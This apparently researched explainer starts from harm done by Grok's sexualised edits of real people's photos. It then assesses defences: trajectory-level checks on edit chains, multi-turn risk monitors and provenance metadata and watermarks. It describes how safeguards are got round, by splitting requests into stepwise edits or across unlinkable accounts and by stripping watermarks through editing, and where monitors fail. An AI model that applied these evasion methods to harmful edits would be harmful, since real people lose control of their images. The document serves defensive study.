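People whose photographs others have altered describe losing control of their own image. One woman wrote on X on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself, saying "I didn't give you my permission" and demanding its immediate deletion. Morgan said that for a moment she did not recognise herself, and she felt that the edit had erased the hospital appointments and bullying she had been through. Her reaction matters for policy because most viewers would find the picture flattering, or at least harmless.

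These individual accounts can't show how many people suffer lasting distress or how it affects their work and relationships. By 3 March, police in Ireland had 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. The number of people affected is probably higher than any count of complaints, because a victim has to discover the picture before reporting it. Three teenagers from Tennessee who sued xAI in March say a Grok user altered pictures of them without their knowledge.

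The public setting made the Grok case worse, because a victim on X could find the altered picture directly beneath her own post, where friends and colleagues could see it too. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that Grok's openness and scale set it apart from older tools for making sexual fakes. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. Those figures are for videos on a specialised site, so they aren't directly comparable with counts of Grok's images.

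X often deleted images late or incompletely. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January, the day after the second restriction. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, anyone who had the picture's direct web address could still view it.

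## Would checking the whole series of edits work better?

A trajectory check evaluates each edit together with the source image and the earlier edits, so it can enforce some rules that a per-step check can't. No published study appears to have tested one on edit chains that break a content policy. The closest evidence comes from safety monitors for text chat and from an image-editing system that protects the unedited parts of a picture. Some of the monitors can detect harm that builds up over several turns, but most of their alarms would probably be false in ordinary use.

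### Comparing every output with the source image

The simplest design keeps the source image x₀ and compares every new output with it, not just with the previous image. If an estate agent's editing service kept the photograph of the bare room, it could detect a sofa added in an earlier edit even when the latest request was only to brighten the window.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an editing system on this principle in *ConserveEdit*. Before editing starts, the system turns the instruction and the source image into what they call a contract. The contract lists the requested change, the area where the editor may make it, the things that must stay the same, and how much each may vary. For each protected thing, the system stores measurements from the source image, such as a face-recognition profile or the words on a sign.

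An ordinary editor then produces several candidate pictures. The system pastes only the permitted area of each candidate onto the current picture xₜ and puts the result, x⁺, through three tests:

- Progress: f(x₀, x⁺) − f(x₀, xₜ) ≥ δ
- Drift: D(x₀, x⁺) ≤ ε for every protected thing
- Quality: q(x⁺) ≥ q_min

Here f measures how fully the picture carries out the request, D measures how much a protected thing has changed since the source image, and q measures how good the picture looks. If no candidate passes all three tests, the system discards them and tries again, for example with a smaller area. Separate tests prevent a well-drawn sofa from making up for a slightly different face, which could happen if the system added the three scores together.

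Because the drift test always uses x₀, the limit ε holds after any number of steps. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the test used the current picture instead, drift could grow in proportion to the number of steps. The portrait service that let through ten small changes to a face had this weakness.

They ran the system on 1,053 edits from MagicBrush, a public collection of editing sessions, with Qwen-Image-Edit as the editor. In 90 of the edits, a face or some text lay close to the area to be changed. When software outlined that area and the system pasted in the editor's first attempt without testing it, a protected face or text changed in 48% of cases. With the three tests, the figure fell to 2%. The full system achieved what the paper calls constrained success, a change in the requested direction without such damage, in 53% of cases, and left the picture alone in 32%. A version that combined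 the scores into one number also did little damage, but it left the picture alone in 68% of cases and succeeded in only 23%.

The improvement is real but limited in scope. When people drew the outlines by hand, simple pasting already succeeded 80% of the time, so the tests mainly make up for poor automatic outlines. Each instruction also had its own starting picture and at most two rounds of attempts. The experiment therefore covers repeated attempts at one request rather than a user's chain of many requests.

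ConserveEdit also measures fidelity, not compliance with a policy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't determine whether an edit is acceptable. A faked photograph of a politician's arrest could pass all three, because the politician's face would match the source image. A policy check would still compare the output with x₀, but it would check for other changes, such as whether the same person now wears less or stands beside people who weren't there.

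Some material for training such a check already exists. *SafetyPairs* (2025) edited unsafe pictures just enough to make them safe, producing pairs that differ mainly in the forbidden detail. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Nano Banana, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Both teams made their pairs to train or test checks on single pictures, but a service could also show a model both pictures and ask what changed.

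Image drift would cause problems for any such check. At the rate of face drift that Ren and colleagues measured for GPT-Image-2, a limit of 0.10 on total change would stop a typical customer at the third edit because of the editor's own errors. The comparison would be much more useful with an editor that drifts less, or one that pastes only the edited area into the original.

### Adding up risk until it crosses a threshold

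Operators of text chatbots have the same problem, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look acceptable. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. After each turn t, their basic method computes a score from three signals:

CRA(t) = 0.35 × S₁(t) + 0.45 × S₂(t) + 0.20 × S₃(t)

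Each signal is scaled to run from 0 to 1. S₁ measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose. S₂ measures how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed so far. S₃ rises when the chatbot refuses less often than before, and stays at 0.5 when there is no trend. The weights and the warning threshold of 0.45 are the paper's defaults.

Suppose an estate agent adds furniture to the photograph of the bare room in four edits. In this example, S₁ is the distance from the source image and S₂ is the share of the room's visible contents that isn't real. The service never refuses, so S₃ stays at 0.5.

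| Edit | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | CRA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the walls | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.135 |
| Add a bookshelf | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.260 |
| Add a sofa | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.385 |
| Add a coffee table | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.510 |

The fourth edit crosses the threshold, although each edit after the first adds only 0.125. But a homeowner trying out furniture would get the same scores. The sum measures how much the picture has changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change breaks a rule.

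The basic formula did poorly even on the text conversations it was designed for. Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half built up to something harmful, and half were harmless conversations on matching topics. On the 240 conversations kept for testing, the formula had an AUROC of 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the formula also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

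They then trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, on the same signals and a few others, such as the length of each reply. CRA-Net scored 0.993, but only 0.829 after a language model reworded the phrases used to build the conversations, so it had partly learned to recognise stock phrases. CRA-Net DA, a version trained to ignore the type of attack, scored 0.919 both before and after the rewording.

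### How the detectors did on human-written attacks

For a harder test, Mishra and colleagues combined 750 escalating conversations from an existing collection of attacks by human testers with 222 ordinary chats. Every conversation had three user turns, so length could not distinguish the attacks from the ordinary chats. They also tested two general safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which read the whole conversation.

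| Detector | AUROC on human-written conversations |
|---|---|
| Basic formula | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |

The basic formula usually rated ordinary conversations as riskier than attacks. One likely reason is that ordinary people change the subject more than attackers do, and the formula counts a change of subject as risk. Llama Guard 3 did poorly on human conversations despite having scored 0.996 on the generated ones.

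Ranking conversations well also doesn't guarantee that a detector will be useful at a fixed threshold. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had chosen on generated conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. According to the paper's table, Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless conversation at a setting that caught 90% of attacks, but with an AUROC of 0.997 it could have flagged at most about 3%. One of the two figures must be wrong or reflect an unusual way of setting the threshold.

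CRA-Net did worse on kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained it on four kinds and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.63, and for two of the five kinds it fell below 0.5. An image service that trained a detector on known types of edit chain could expect a similar drop when users found a new one.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a more principled way to set the threshold. The developer collects recorded attacks, marks the turn at which each one became harmful, and picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them in time. With n recorded attacks and a target rate γ, "enough" means at least (n + 1) × γ. For 99 attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 90 of them. The system will then have at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time.

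The guarantee holds for any scoring method, but only if new attacks come from the same mix as the recorded ones. CRA-Net's 20.7% shows how far a detector's performance can fall when they don't. The guarantee also doesn't protect innocent users from false refusals, since a system that ended every conversation at the start would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues therefore worked on the scoring method too, and report fewer false refusals than with the classifiers they started from.

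### Looking ahead before making the edit

A service can also ask its model to describe the image it is about to generate and decide whether it is safe before drawing it. Wang and colleagues, who reported the first results on stepwise editing, tested this defence in the preprint *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) and called it Think-Twice Prompting. Combining the description and the safety decision worked better than using either alone on every model they tested.

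The defence stopped over 95% of the stepwise requests. It probably helps because the description brings together a forbidden meaning that is spread over several instructions. The researchers added the extra text after each user's message because they had no access to the services' system prompts. A real service would put it where the user couldn't remove it.

The success rate covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The method also looks only one picture ahead. It benefits from the earlier instructions when they are still in the conversation, but if the user has uploaded the latest picture to a new conversation, the description starts from that picture alone.

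In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict harm further ahead in text chat. After each turn, their system, RECAST, estimates whether the conversation will become harmful within the next three turns. They trained it on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. In tests, it warned of 88.3% of the harmful outcomes, on average 2.41 turns in advance, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations.

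RECAST stopped fewer live attacks than its warning rate might suggest. Lin and colleagues ran four automated attack methods against three chatbots, and RECAST reduced the average success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. An existing defence that also uses the conversation's history reduced it to 45.7%, and combining RECAST with Qwen3Guard reduced it to 40.4%.

One of their examples shows a basic limit on forecasting. A harmless conversation and a harmful one both began with four turns about preventing car theft, and RECAST gave both a low score. In the harmful conversation, the score jumped to 0.85 at the fifth turn, when the user began to compile the earlier information into a list of weaknesses. Before that, nothing in the two conversations justified treating them differently. The same would be true of a photographer and a forger who both begin by correcting the light in a portrait.

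### Giving a judge the whole history

A more direct design is to give an AI judge every picture and instruction in the session. Ye and colleagues use such a judge to score how well AI editors follow instructions. The judge goes through the session in order and compares each picture with the one before. It also checks any rule the user set at the start, such as making everything added later yellow. A session fails if any edit in it fails.

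A service could replace the rule about yellow with a rule from its policy, for example that the person in the first photograph must not end up in a sexual context. It should also have the judge compare the last picture directly with the first.

The text studies favour this design over hand-built signals. When models read each of Mishra and colleagues' conversations in full, the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini made no ranking errors on the generated ones, and Qwen3Guard came first on the human-written ones. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports that the same detector judged conversations more accurately when it received all the user's messages so far than when it received only the latest. The test set was demanding because 18% of its conversations contained harmful or toxic words but had harmless aims.

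Image edits may be harder to judge than text conversations, where a judge can find the incriminating sentence in the transcript. With images, the judge has to notice a slightly altered neckline or an extra person in the background and distinguish it from image drift.

Researchers could test this with existing tools. Lee and colleagues note that their four-turn task could reveal whether a service's filter uses the conversation's history or evaluates each turn on its own, though they tested complete services and didn't build a trajectory check. A direct test would run the same chains of edits through both a per-step check and a trajectory check. It should include pairs of chains that start from different source images but end in the same picture, since these can be told apart only by their history, and many long, harmless chains to count false alarms.

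### Reviewing accounts afterwards

OpenAI already checks longer histories for one risk, biological misuse. According to its safety report on ChatGPT Images 2.5, it reviews conversations after the fact, using human reviewers alongside reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology. The review also uses results from the monitor that checks individual images. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse.

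This design has two advantages over a check that runs during editing. Users don't have to wait for the result, so the service can use slower models and human reviewers. The service can also link conversations by the same user, which would uncover a chain of edits split across different days.

By the time the whole series can be reviewed, the forbidden picture already exists. Suspending the account may still interrupt a biological misuse project that takes weeks. But someone who makes a sexualised picture of a classmate only has to download it once, and closing the account doesn't delete that copy. Reviewing afterwards is therefore better at stopping repeat offenders and operations that produce many fakes than at protecting the first victim.

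The report also says OpenAI has broadened its monitoring outside live requests and runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. It doesn't mention reviewing edit chains, or reviewing accounts for deceptive pictures of real adults.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because abuse is rare compared with ordinary editing, even an accurate check will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is abusive, and a check of the whole series of edits catches 90% of abusive sessions while flagging 2% of innocent ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 900 abusive sessions and 19,980 innocent ones, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

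| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive sessions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent sessions | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

About 4% of the alarms (900 of 20,880) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the check could flag at most about 0.09% of innocent sessions.

With RECAST's rates of 88.3% and 12.3%, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. That is probably too pessimistic, because Lin and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that resembled attacks. Better figures are possible in text chat, where *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a set of safety classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. If a check caught 90% of abusive sessions and flagged 0.38% of innocent ones, about 19% of its alarms would be correct.

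A detector's threshold matters as much as the detector itself. When Mishra and colleagues set a version of CRA-Net to catch 90% of their generated attacks, it flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary chats, and a version of CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. After they used those same chats to choose a new threshold, CRA-Net DA flagged none of them and still caught every generated attack in the test. This is encouraging, but a fresh set of chats would have been a fairer test.

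A low share of correct alarms is tolerable if the consequences of an alarm are mild. A service could respond by asking what the picture is for, adding a visible label, or running a slower, more careful check. If that second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about two-thirds of the sessions it flagged would be abusive. In practice the two checks would share some mistakes, so the proportion would be lower. Suspending 20,880 accounts on the first alarm would punish almost 20,000 innocent people.

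### Long sessions, delay and stored pictures

A trajectory check has more evidence in a long session, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each edit, about 3% of innocent 30-edit sessions will set it off. Lin and colleagues found that RECAST's false alarms rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more, while the share of harmful outcomes it warned about rose from 79.4% to 93.2%.

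The increase isn't inevitable. *SpecGuard* (2026), another monitor for text conversations, did no worse on the longest conversations, measured by a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But its longest group included conversations as short as five turns, while a professional may make dozens of adjustments to one portrait. A check that treats length as a sign of risk would harm those professionals first.

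The delay depends on the design. RECAST added 48 milliseconds per turn, about 1.4% of the time the chatbots took to answer. Mishra and colleagues' signals took 73 milliseconds to compute at eight turns but 1.7 seconds at 128, because the program reprocessed the whole conversation each time. ConserveEdit can require up to eight times as much computation as a single edit, but nearly all of that goes to generating extra candidates. A service that only compared the finished picture with x₀ would avoid most of it.

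Storage is a more serious concern. To compare the tenth picture with the first, a service has to keep the first, or at least measurements taken from it. Within one conversation, it usually has the pictures already. To connect separate uploads, it would need to keep photographs for days or weeks, including some of people who never used the service and don't know it has their picture. A face-recognition profile takes less space than a photograph but is nearly as sensitive, since it can identify the same person elsewhere. Much of the loss of privacy would therefore fall on the people the check protects.

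Keeping less also has a drawback. For long conversations, Mishra and colleagues suggest dropping low-risk details and letting old ones fade, but they warn that a system with a short memory could miss something that came up at turn 5 and returned at turn 45.

### When the history is missing

All these designs fail if the service can't tell which edits belong together, for example because the user has opened a second account or moved to another company's editor.

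Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analysed this problem for text services, where an attacker splits a harmful task into acceptable requests, sends them under identities that nobody can connect, and combines the answers elsewhere. They prove that, for an attacker who follows a fixed plan without retries, the best possible balance between safety and usefulness depends entirely on how innocent requests are grouped. A useful defence is possible if ordinary users have lasting, recognisable accounts, but not if innocent requests also arrive from fresh identities that look just like the attacker's. Tests with 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests supported the result.

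Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something outside the requests, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. An image service has one advantage, because someone building an edit chain has to upload the latest picture, which contains the results of all the earlier edits, while an attacker who splits up a text task can keep the pieces apart until the end. The service may still be able to recover part of the history from the file.

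### The case for better per-step checks

A company with a limited budget might do better to improve its checks on each step first. An accurate check on the last picture is enough to enforce rules that apply only to the final image. It doesn't require storing photographs or linking accounts, and it works on pictures that began in another company's editor.

Existing image checks leave a lot of room for improvement. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that the moderation systems it tested were usually right when they flagged a picture but missed many harmful ones. Piao and colleagues found that many image guards had learned one fixed policy and did badly when the rules changed, so they trained a guard that reads the policy along with the picture. On UnsafeBench, the collection that supplied the images for EditSafetyBench, their guard scored 72.2 overall, compared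 with 43.6 for QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard. The gap was widest on political images (74.9 to 12.2) and also large on deceptive ones (66.7 to 23.0). The best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 56.5 overall, so part of the gap reflects QwenGuard-7B's weak performance.

Checks can improve without bothering more innocent users. *InGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works inside the image generator, where it checks the prompt and an early estimate of the unfinished picture. Compared with a guard outside the generator, it was at least as good at safety on five open models, with a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8%, and disturbed harmless requests 57.5 to 73.5% less. So far it handles only pictures made from text. For editing, Yang and colleagues call for guards that reason about the picture and the instruction together.

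Even better per-step checks could not enforce rules that depend on how an output differs from the source image. The most promising use of a trajectory check is therefore to compare outputs with the source image only when a chain starts from an uploaded photograph that seems to show a real person, and to leave the rest to per-step checks. The service would then store fewer pictures and misjudge fewer innocent sessions. If 1 in 100 of those chains were abusive, instead of 1 in 1,000, and the check had 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, about 31% of its alarms would be correct.

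## Can provenance metadata show a reviewer how an image was made?

Provenance metadata can show how an image was made if every program that handled the image wrote an accurate record and nothing deleted those records. The metadata is signed information, attached to a file, that records where the file came from and how it changed. With a complete set of records, a reviewer could see that a picture began as a camera photograph and went through three AI edits. But taking a screenshot loses the records, and they don't have to include the user's instructions. OpenAI, Google and xAI don't appear to have said that they use these records to decide how strictly to check an edit.

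### What a C2PA record contains

The main open standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes OpenAI. Apps show the standard's records to users as Content Credentials. By July 2026 the standard had reached version 2.4.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), calls a single record a manifest. A manifest contains assertions, a claim and a digital signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture or what an editor did to it. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature is on the claim. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it against the signer's certificate. C2PA (2025) chose established technology for this, including X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove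 their identity.

One assertion ties the manifest to the picture by means of a hash, a short code that a program computes from the bytes of a file. If h is the hash in the manifest and H is the hash function, checking software tests whether

H(x) = h

for the file x it has received, leaving out the part of the file that holds the manifest. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, so the test fails. It fails in the same way whether somebody lightened one corner or added a sofa, so a mismatch shows only that the file has changed.

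### Actions and ingredients

The actions assertion is one of the two types of assertion that matter most for edit chains. It lists what a program did to the picture, using standard names such as "cropped", "edited" or "adjusted color". The first action is "created" for a new picture and "opened" for an existing one. Version 2.2 of the specification, also called C2PA's *Content Credentials*, has an "unknown" action for programs that can detect that something happened but not what.

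C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, gives separate labels to images that a model made entirely and images that a model altered or enhanced. A photograph with an AI-generated sofa added to it would get the second label.

An ingredient assertion describes another file that went into the picture and records one of three relationships. The ingredient can be the parent, meaning the picture that the program opened and changed; a component, such as a logo placed in a corner; or an input to a process, such as a reference photograph supplied to an AI model. If the ingredient has its own manifest, the new manifest links to it, and the new file can carry both. A file can therefore contain the records of its parent, its parent's parent and so on.

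### A photograph and three AI edits

Suppose an estate agent photographs the bare living room with a camera that supports C2PA, such as the Google Pixel 10, the Nikon Z6 III or the Leica M11-P (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication*). The agent uploads the photograph to an AI editing service that also supports C2PA, has it paint the walls, and downloads the result. The agent then uploads that file to add a bookshelf, and uploads the new result to add a sofa.

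| Manifest | Signer | Actions | Parent | Hash matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | Camera maker | Created by digital capture | None | x₀, bare room |
| M₁ | Editing service | Opened, then edited with AI | x₀, with a link to M₀ | x₁, green walls |
| M₂ | Editing service | Opened, then edited with AI | x₁, with a link to M₁ | x₂, bookshelf added |
| M₃ | Editing service | Opened, then edited with AI | x₂, with a link to M₂ | x₃, sofa added |

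A reviewer receives only x₃, but the file contains all four manifests. Checking software can work back to the source in four steps:

1. It computes the hash of x₃ and compares it with the hash in M₃.
2. It checks the signature on M₃ and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list.
3. It follows the link from M₃ to M₂, and confirms that nobody has altered M₂ since the service signed M₃.
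4. It does the same for M₁ and M₀. M₀ begins with "created" and has no parent, so the search ends there.

The reviewer now knows that the picture began as a camera photo, that an AI service edited it three times, and which order the versions came in.

The hashes of the earlier pictures are harder to check. M₀ contains the hash of x₀, but the file doesn't contain x₀, so the software has nothing to compare the hash with. The reviewer has to trust the signers' claim that M₀ belonged to the photograph of the bare room. If the agent still has the original camera file, the reviewer can ask for it and check it against M₀. A match would confirm that the camera file is the source image, which a comparison by eye couldn't do.

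### What the record leaves out

M₃ in the example shows that the service edited the picture with AI, but not that the agent asked for a sofa. A service can attach the instruction as an input, but C2PA warns that instructions may contain personal information and tells developers to get the writer's consent. A program can also add a short description, which one of C2PA's examples uses to record that AI removed a tree from the background. A separate AI disclosure can name the model and indicate how much human direction it had, for instance that a person guided it with prompts.

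The agent's name is also missing. *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature belongs to the company whose camera or software wrote the manifest. It defines an optional assertion that lets a person prove who they are and what part they played. C2PA once had a field for the people involved in an action, but dropped it in version 2.0.

The file may include thumbnails of the earlier pictures, though it doesn't normally include full copies. C2PA's example of a camera manifest includes a thumbnail, and its specification recommends that a program make a thumbnail of any ingredient that lacks one. A thumbnail of x₀ would show that the room had no sofa or that a woman was wearing a headscarf, but it would probably be too small to reveal that a waist had been slightly narrowed or a face had drifted.

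The record can also mark which part of a picture AI changed. In the tree example, the marked area is a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels. C2PA lets a tool omit this mark if the tool doesn't work on clearly defined areas. Many AI editors fall under this exception because they redraw the whole picture, so an accurate record of their edits would mark all of it. An editor that pastes the changed area back into the original could mark that area accurately.

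### Why the count is a minimum

The edits in the example are easy to count because the agent downloaded and re-uploaded the picture after each one. If the agent had made all three edits in one conversation and saved only the last picture, the service could have written a single manifest. That manifest's list of actions might contain three edits, or one edit with a note that the program repeated it.

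The order of actions is also less certain within one manifest. In version 2.2, the first action must be listed first, but the order of the others has no meaning. Each action can have a time, but the program supplies it without independent confirmation. The links between manifests are better evidence of order, since a manifest can't contain the hash of one that doesn't exist yet.

A list of actions may also be incomplete. A program can mark its list as complete, and C2PA has recommended since version 2.3 that programs record whether it is. Without that mark, a reviewer should assume that there may have been other edits.

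Developers also have reasons to keep histories short. A photographer's thirty adjustments could add thirty manifests to one file, and C2PA says in its guidance that files with fewer manifests are easier to check. Its guide to AI content allows a program to prune or summarise a branch of the history while keeping the record that AI was involved. The summary might still be enough for a viewer to learn whether a picture is AI-made, but a reviewer could no longer use the history to count the edits.

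An AI service can also record the uploaded photograph as an input instead of a parent, and label its own output "created". This is reasonable when the model draws a new picture using the old one as a reference, but software that follows only parent links would stop at the first AI edit and miss the camera photograph. A reviewer's software should follow all three kinds of link. It should also count AI actions instead of manifests, because some manifests only update the metadata.

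### What a service could do with the record at upload

Manifests could separate the two estate agents whose identical uploads a per-step check can't tell apart. The honest photograph's history would begin and end with a camera, while the history of the room furnished with AI would add several edits. If M is the history attached to the uploaded picture, the check becomes

c(Tₖ, xₖ₋₁, xₖ, M)

and can give the two agents different answers.

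A service could first validate the manifests and count the AI edits, which requires no image model. If the recorded history starts with a camera and includes AI edits, the service could look for the source image in its own records, ask the user for it, or fall back on the thumbnail. It could then compare the source with the new output, as a trajectory check does. If it can't get the source, it could send requests that involve a person's body, clothing or surroundings to a slower model or a human reviewer.

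The history would also help a service judge whether the person shown is real. A camera's signature at the start of the history would be evidence that the edits began with a real photograph, even if x₃ looked artificial. Because the thumbnail is stored in the file itself, the service would need to store fewer photographs of strangers.

OpenAI doesn't describe reading provenance metadata when it checks uploaded pictures. Its safety report on Images 2.5 covers provenance in a separate chapter from its safety checks, and its description of the checks on uploads doesn't mention metadata. The safety documents that Google and xAI publish give too little detail about their filters to show whether either company reads it. A company could be reading the metadata without announcing it.

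OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service for developers, available since July 2026, that checks a file for OpenAI's own signals. For Content Credentials, it returns whether the manifest is valid, who issued it, which model made the picture and when. It does not return the number of edits or a link to a source. If another company issued the manifest, the result is "not detected", even if the manifest is valid. OpenAI tells developers to treat a detected signal as evidence of that signal, "not a complete history of a file".

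A developer who wanted an image's history could still read the manifests directly, since the standard is open, but it is harder to get files that still contain them.

### Metadata, watermarks and logs

A watermark here is a hidden signal in an image's pixels that a detector can read. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is one of the most widely used. A service also has its own logs, which may include the images and instructions it received and the account that sent them.

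| | Provenance metadata | Watermark | Service's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and order of edits | As far as each program recorded them | Not from a simple mark | For edits made in that service |
| Instructions | Optional | No | If the service kept them |
| User | Optional | Only if designed for it | Account or other identifier |
| After a screenshot | Lost | May survive | Kept, but hard to match |
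| After re-upload to another site | Depends on the site | May survive | Kept, but hard to match |
| After another company's edit | Continues if that editor supports it | May be destroyed | No record of the new edit |

OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks. It began adding Content Credentials metadata to images in 2024. In April 2026, it reported adding an unnamed watermark, along with internal tools for judging whether an image came from its products. In May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would use SynthID. By the release of Images 2.5 in September, images from ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's developer service had both metadata and a watermark.

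Metadata and watermarks make up for each other's weaknesses. Metadata can hold a detailed history, but it can disappear when someone uploads, resizes or converts a file. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but contains much less information. OpenAI's checking tool may find a SynthID watermark and still be unable to identify the model or the date. A watermark also doesn't show how many times an image has been edited. If a service marks every output, a yes-or-no detector returns the same result for the first and third images in a chain.

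A watermark can reveal more if it contains an ID that leads to a stored manifest. Young and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, consider this combination the most promising. Suppose someone takes a screenshot of x₂, the room with the bookshelf. The screenshot has no metadata, but a detector can read the ID in its pixels, find M₂ in a database, and trace the image's history back to the camera. C2PA allows a program that opens a picture without a manifest to search for a lost one, but the program must note in the new record that it found the manifest this way.

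The recovered history ends at M₂. If someone had then added a sofa in an editor that keeps no records, and the mark had survived, the detector would still find M₂. The hash wouldn't match, but neither would the hash of a screenshot with no further edits, so the reviewer would have to compare the picture with M₂'s thumbnail to notice the sofa.

Logs are the most detailed record, and they avoid this problem as long as the user stays with one service. If the user saves x₂ and uploads the same file the next day, the service can recognise it by an exact hash. To recognise a screenshot of x₂, the service would need a fingerprint, a code designed to stay the same after small changes. But two neighbouring pictures in an edit chain may differ too little to have different fingerprints, so a match could identify the right chain without showing how far along it the picture was.

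Fingerprints can also match the wrong picture, and Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches. If, hypothetically, unrelated pictures matched once in a billion comparisons, a search through ten billion stored pictures would return about ten false matches. Without human review, even one could lead a service to wrongly accuse a user of altering somebody's photograph.

### How well the records survive

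OpenAI warns that metadata can be lost when an image is uploaded or downloaded, but doesn't say how often this happens. The rate probably differs between sites, and between posting a picture and sending it as a file. Young and colleagues urge social media sites to preserve the details of where a picture was edited and to let users download the full manifest. A service deciding whether to rely on metadata should first measure what share of its own uploads still have a valid manifest, which would take little effort.

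Research suggests that watermarks survive AI editing less reliably than they survive screenshots. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) tested three leading watermarks, StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE, and found that editing with diffusion models could effectively destroy all of them. The paper didn't test SynthID, so its results don't show how well OpenAI's or Google's watermarks would survive. OpenAI says only that SynthID may survive some transformations.

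AI editing can remove a watermark because it redraws the image, which also causes image drift. A watermark is a faint pattern that viewers aren't supposed to notice, so the edited image can look right without it. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) treats an edit as a random transformation and calculates how much information about the watermark's hidden message remains. It concludes that a watermark that survives ordinary processing, such as compression, won't necessarily survive AI editing.

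For a chain of edits, a standard result in information theory gives a simple rule. If m is the message in the original watermark and I measures how much a picture reveals about it, then

I(m; xₖ) ≤ I(m; xₖ₋₁)

as long as the editor has no other access to the message. Later edits can preserve what is left of the mark or lose more of it, but they can't restore it.

Reading a watermark's ID is harder than detecting that the watermark exists. Suppose the ID is 100 bits long, every ID is equally likely, and the picture retains only 40 bits of information about it. By Fano's inequality, any decoder will get the full ID wrong at least 1 − (40 + 1)/100, or 59%, of the time. A yes-or-no detector might still work, so a reviewer could learn that AI was involved in a heavily edited picture but be unable to find its manifest.

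How fast this happens over many edits is still an open question. If a mark had an independent 90% chance of surviving each edit, it would survive ten edits 35% of the time. Real edits aren't independent, since a mark that survives one edit will probably survive the next. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) benchmarks detection after AI editing, using public models and a public collection of photographs. To find out what happens in practice, researchers would have to pass marked pictures through several commercial editors in turn and test for every mark after each edit.

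Whether a mark survives editing matters less within a single service, because the service can add a new one to each output. The weak point is an editor that adds no mark of its own, such as an open model on a user's computer. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) proposes editing software that preserves an existing watermark. This would help with honest users, but people who want to hide an image's history can choose different software.

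### When the record is missing

A missing manifest doesn't show that a picture is real, or that anyone has hidden anything. OpenAI's help page lists several innocent explanations, including pictures made before the signals existed, unsupported file types and metadata lost in sharing. Most older photographs never had a manifest.

A missing manifest could become more informative as provenance metadata is more widely adopted. Suppose that 1 upload in 1,000 is part of an abusive chain, and that 99% of abusive uploads and 90% of innocent ones have no manifest. A missing manifest then raises the chance of abuse only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000. If only 20% of innocent uploads lacked one, the chance would rise to about 5 in 1,000. That might justify an extra automated check, but more than 99% of the uploads checked would still be innocent.

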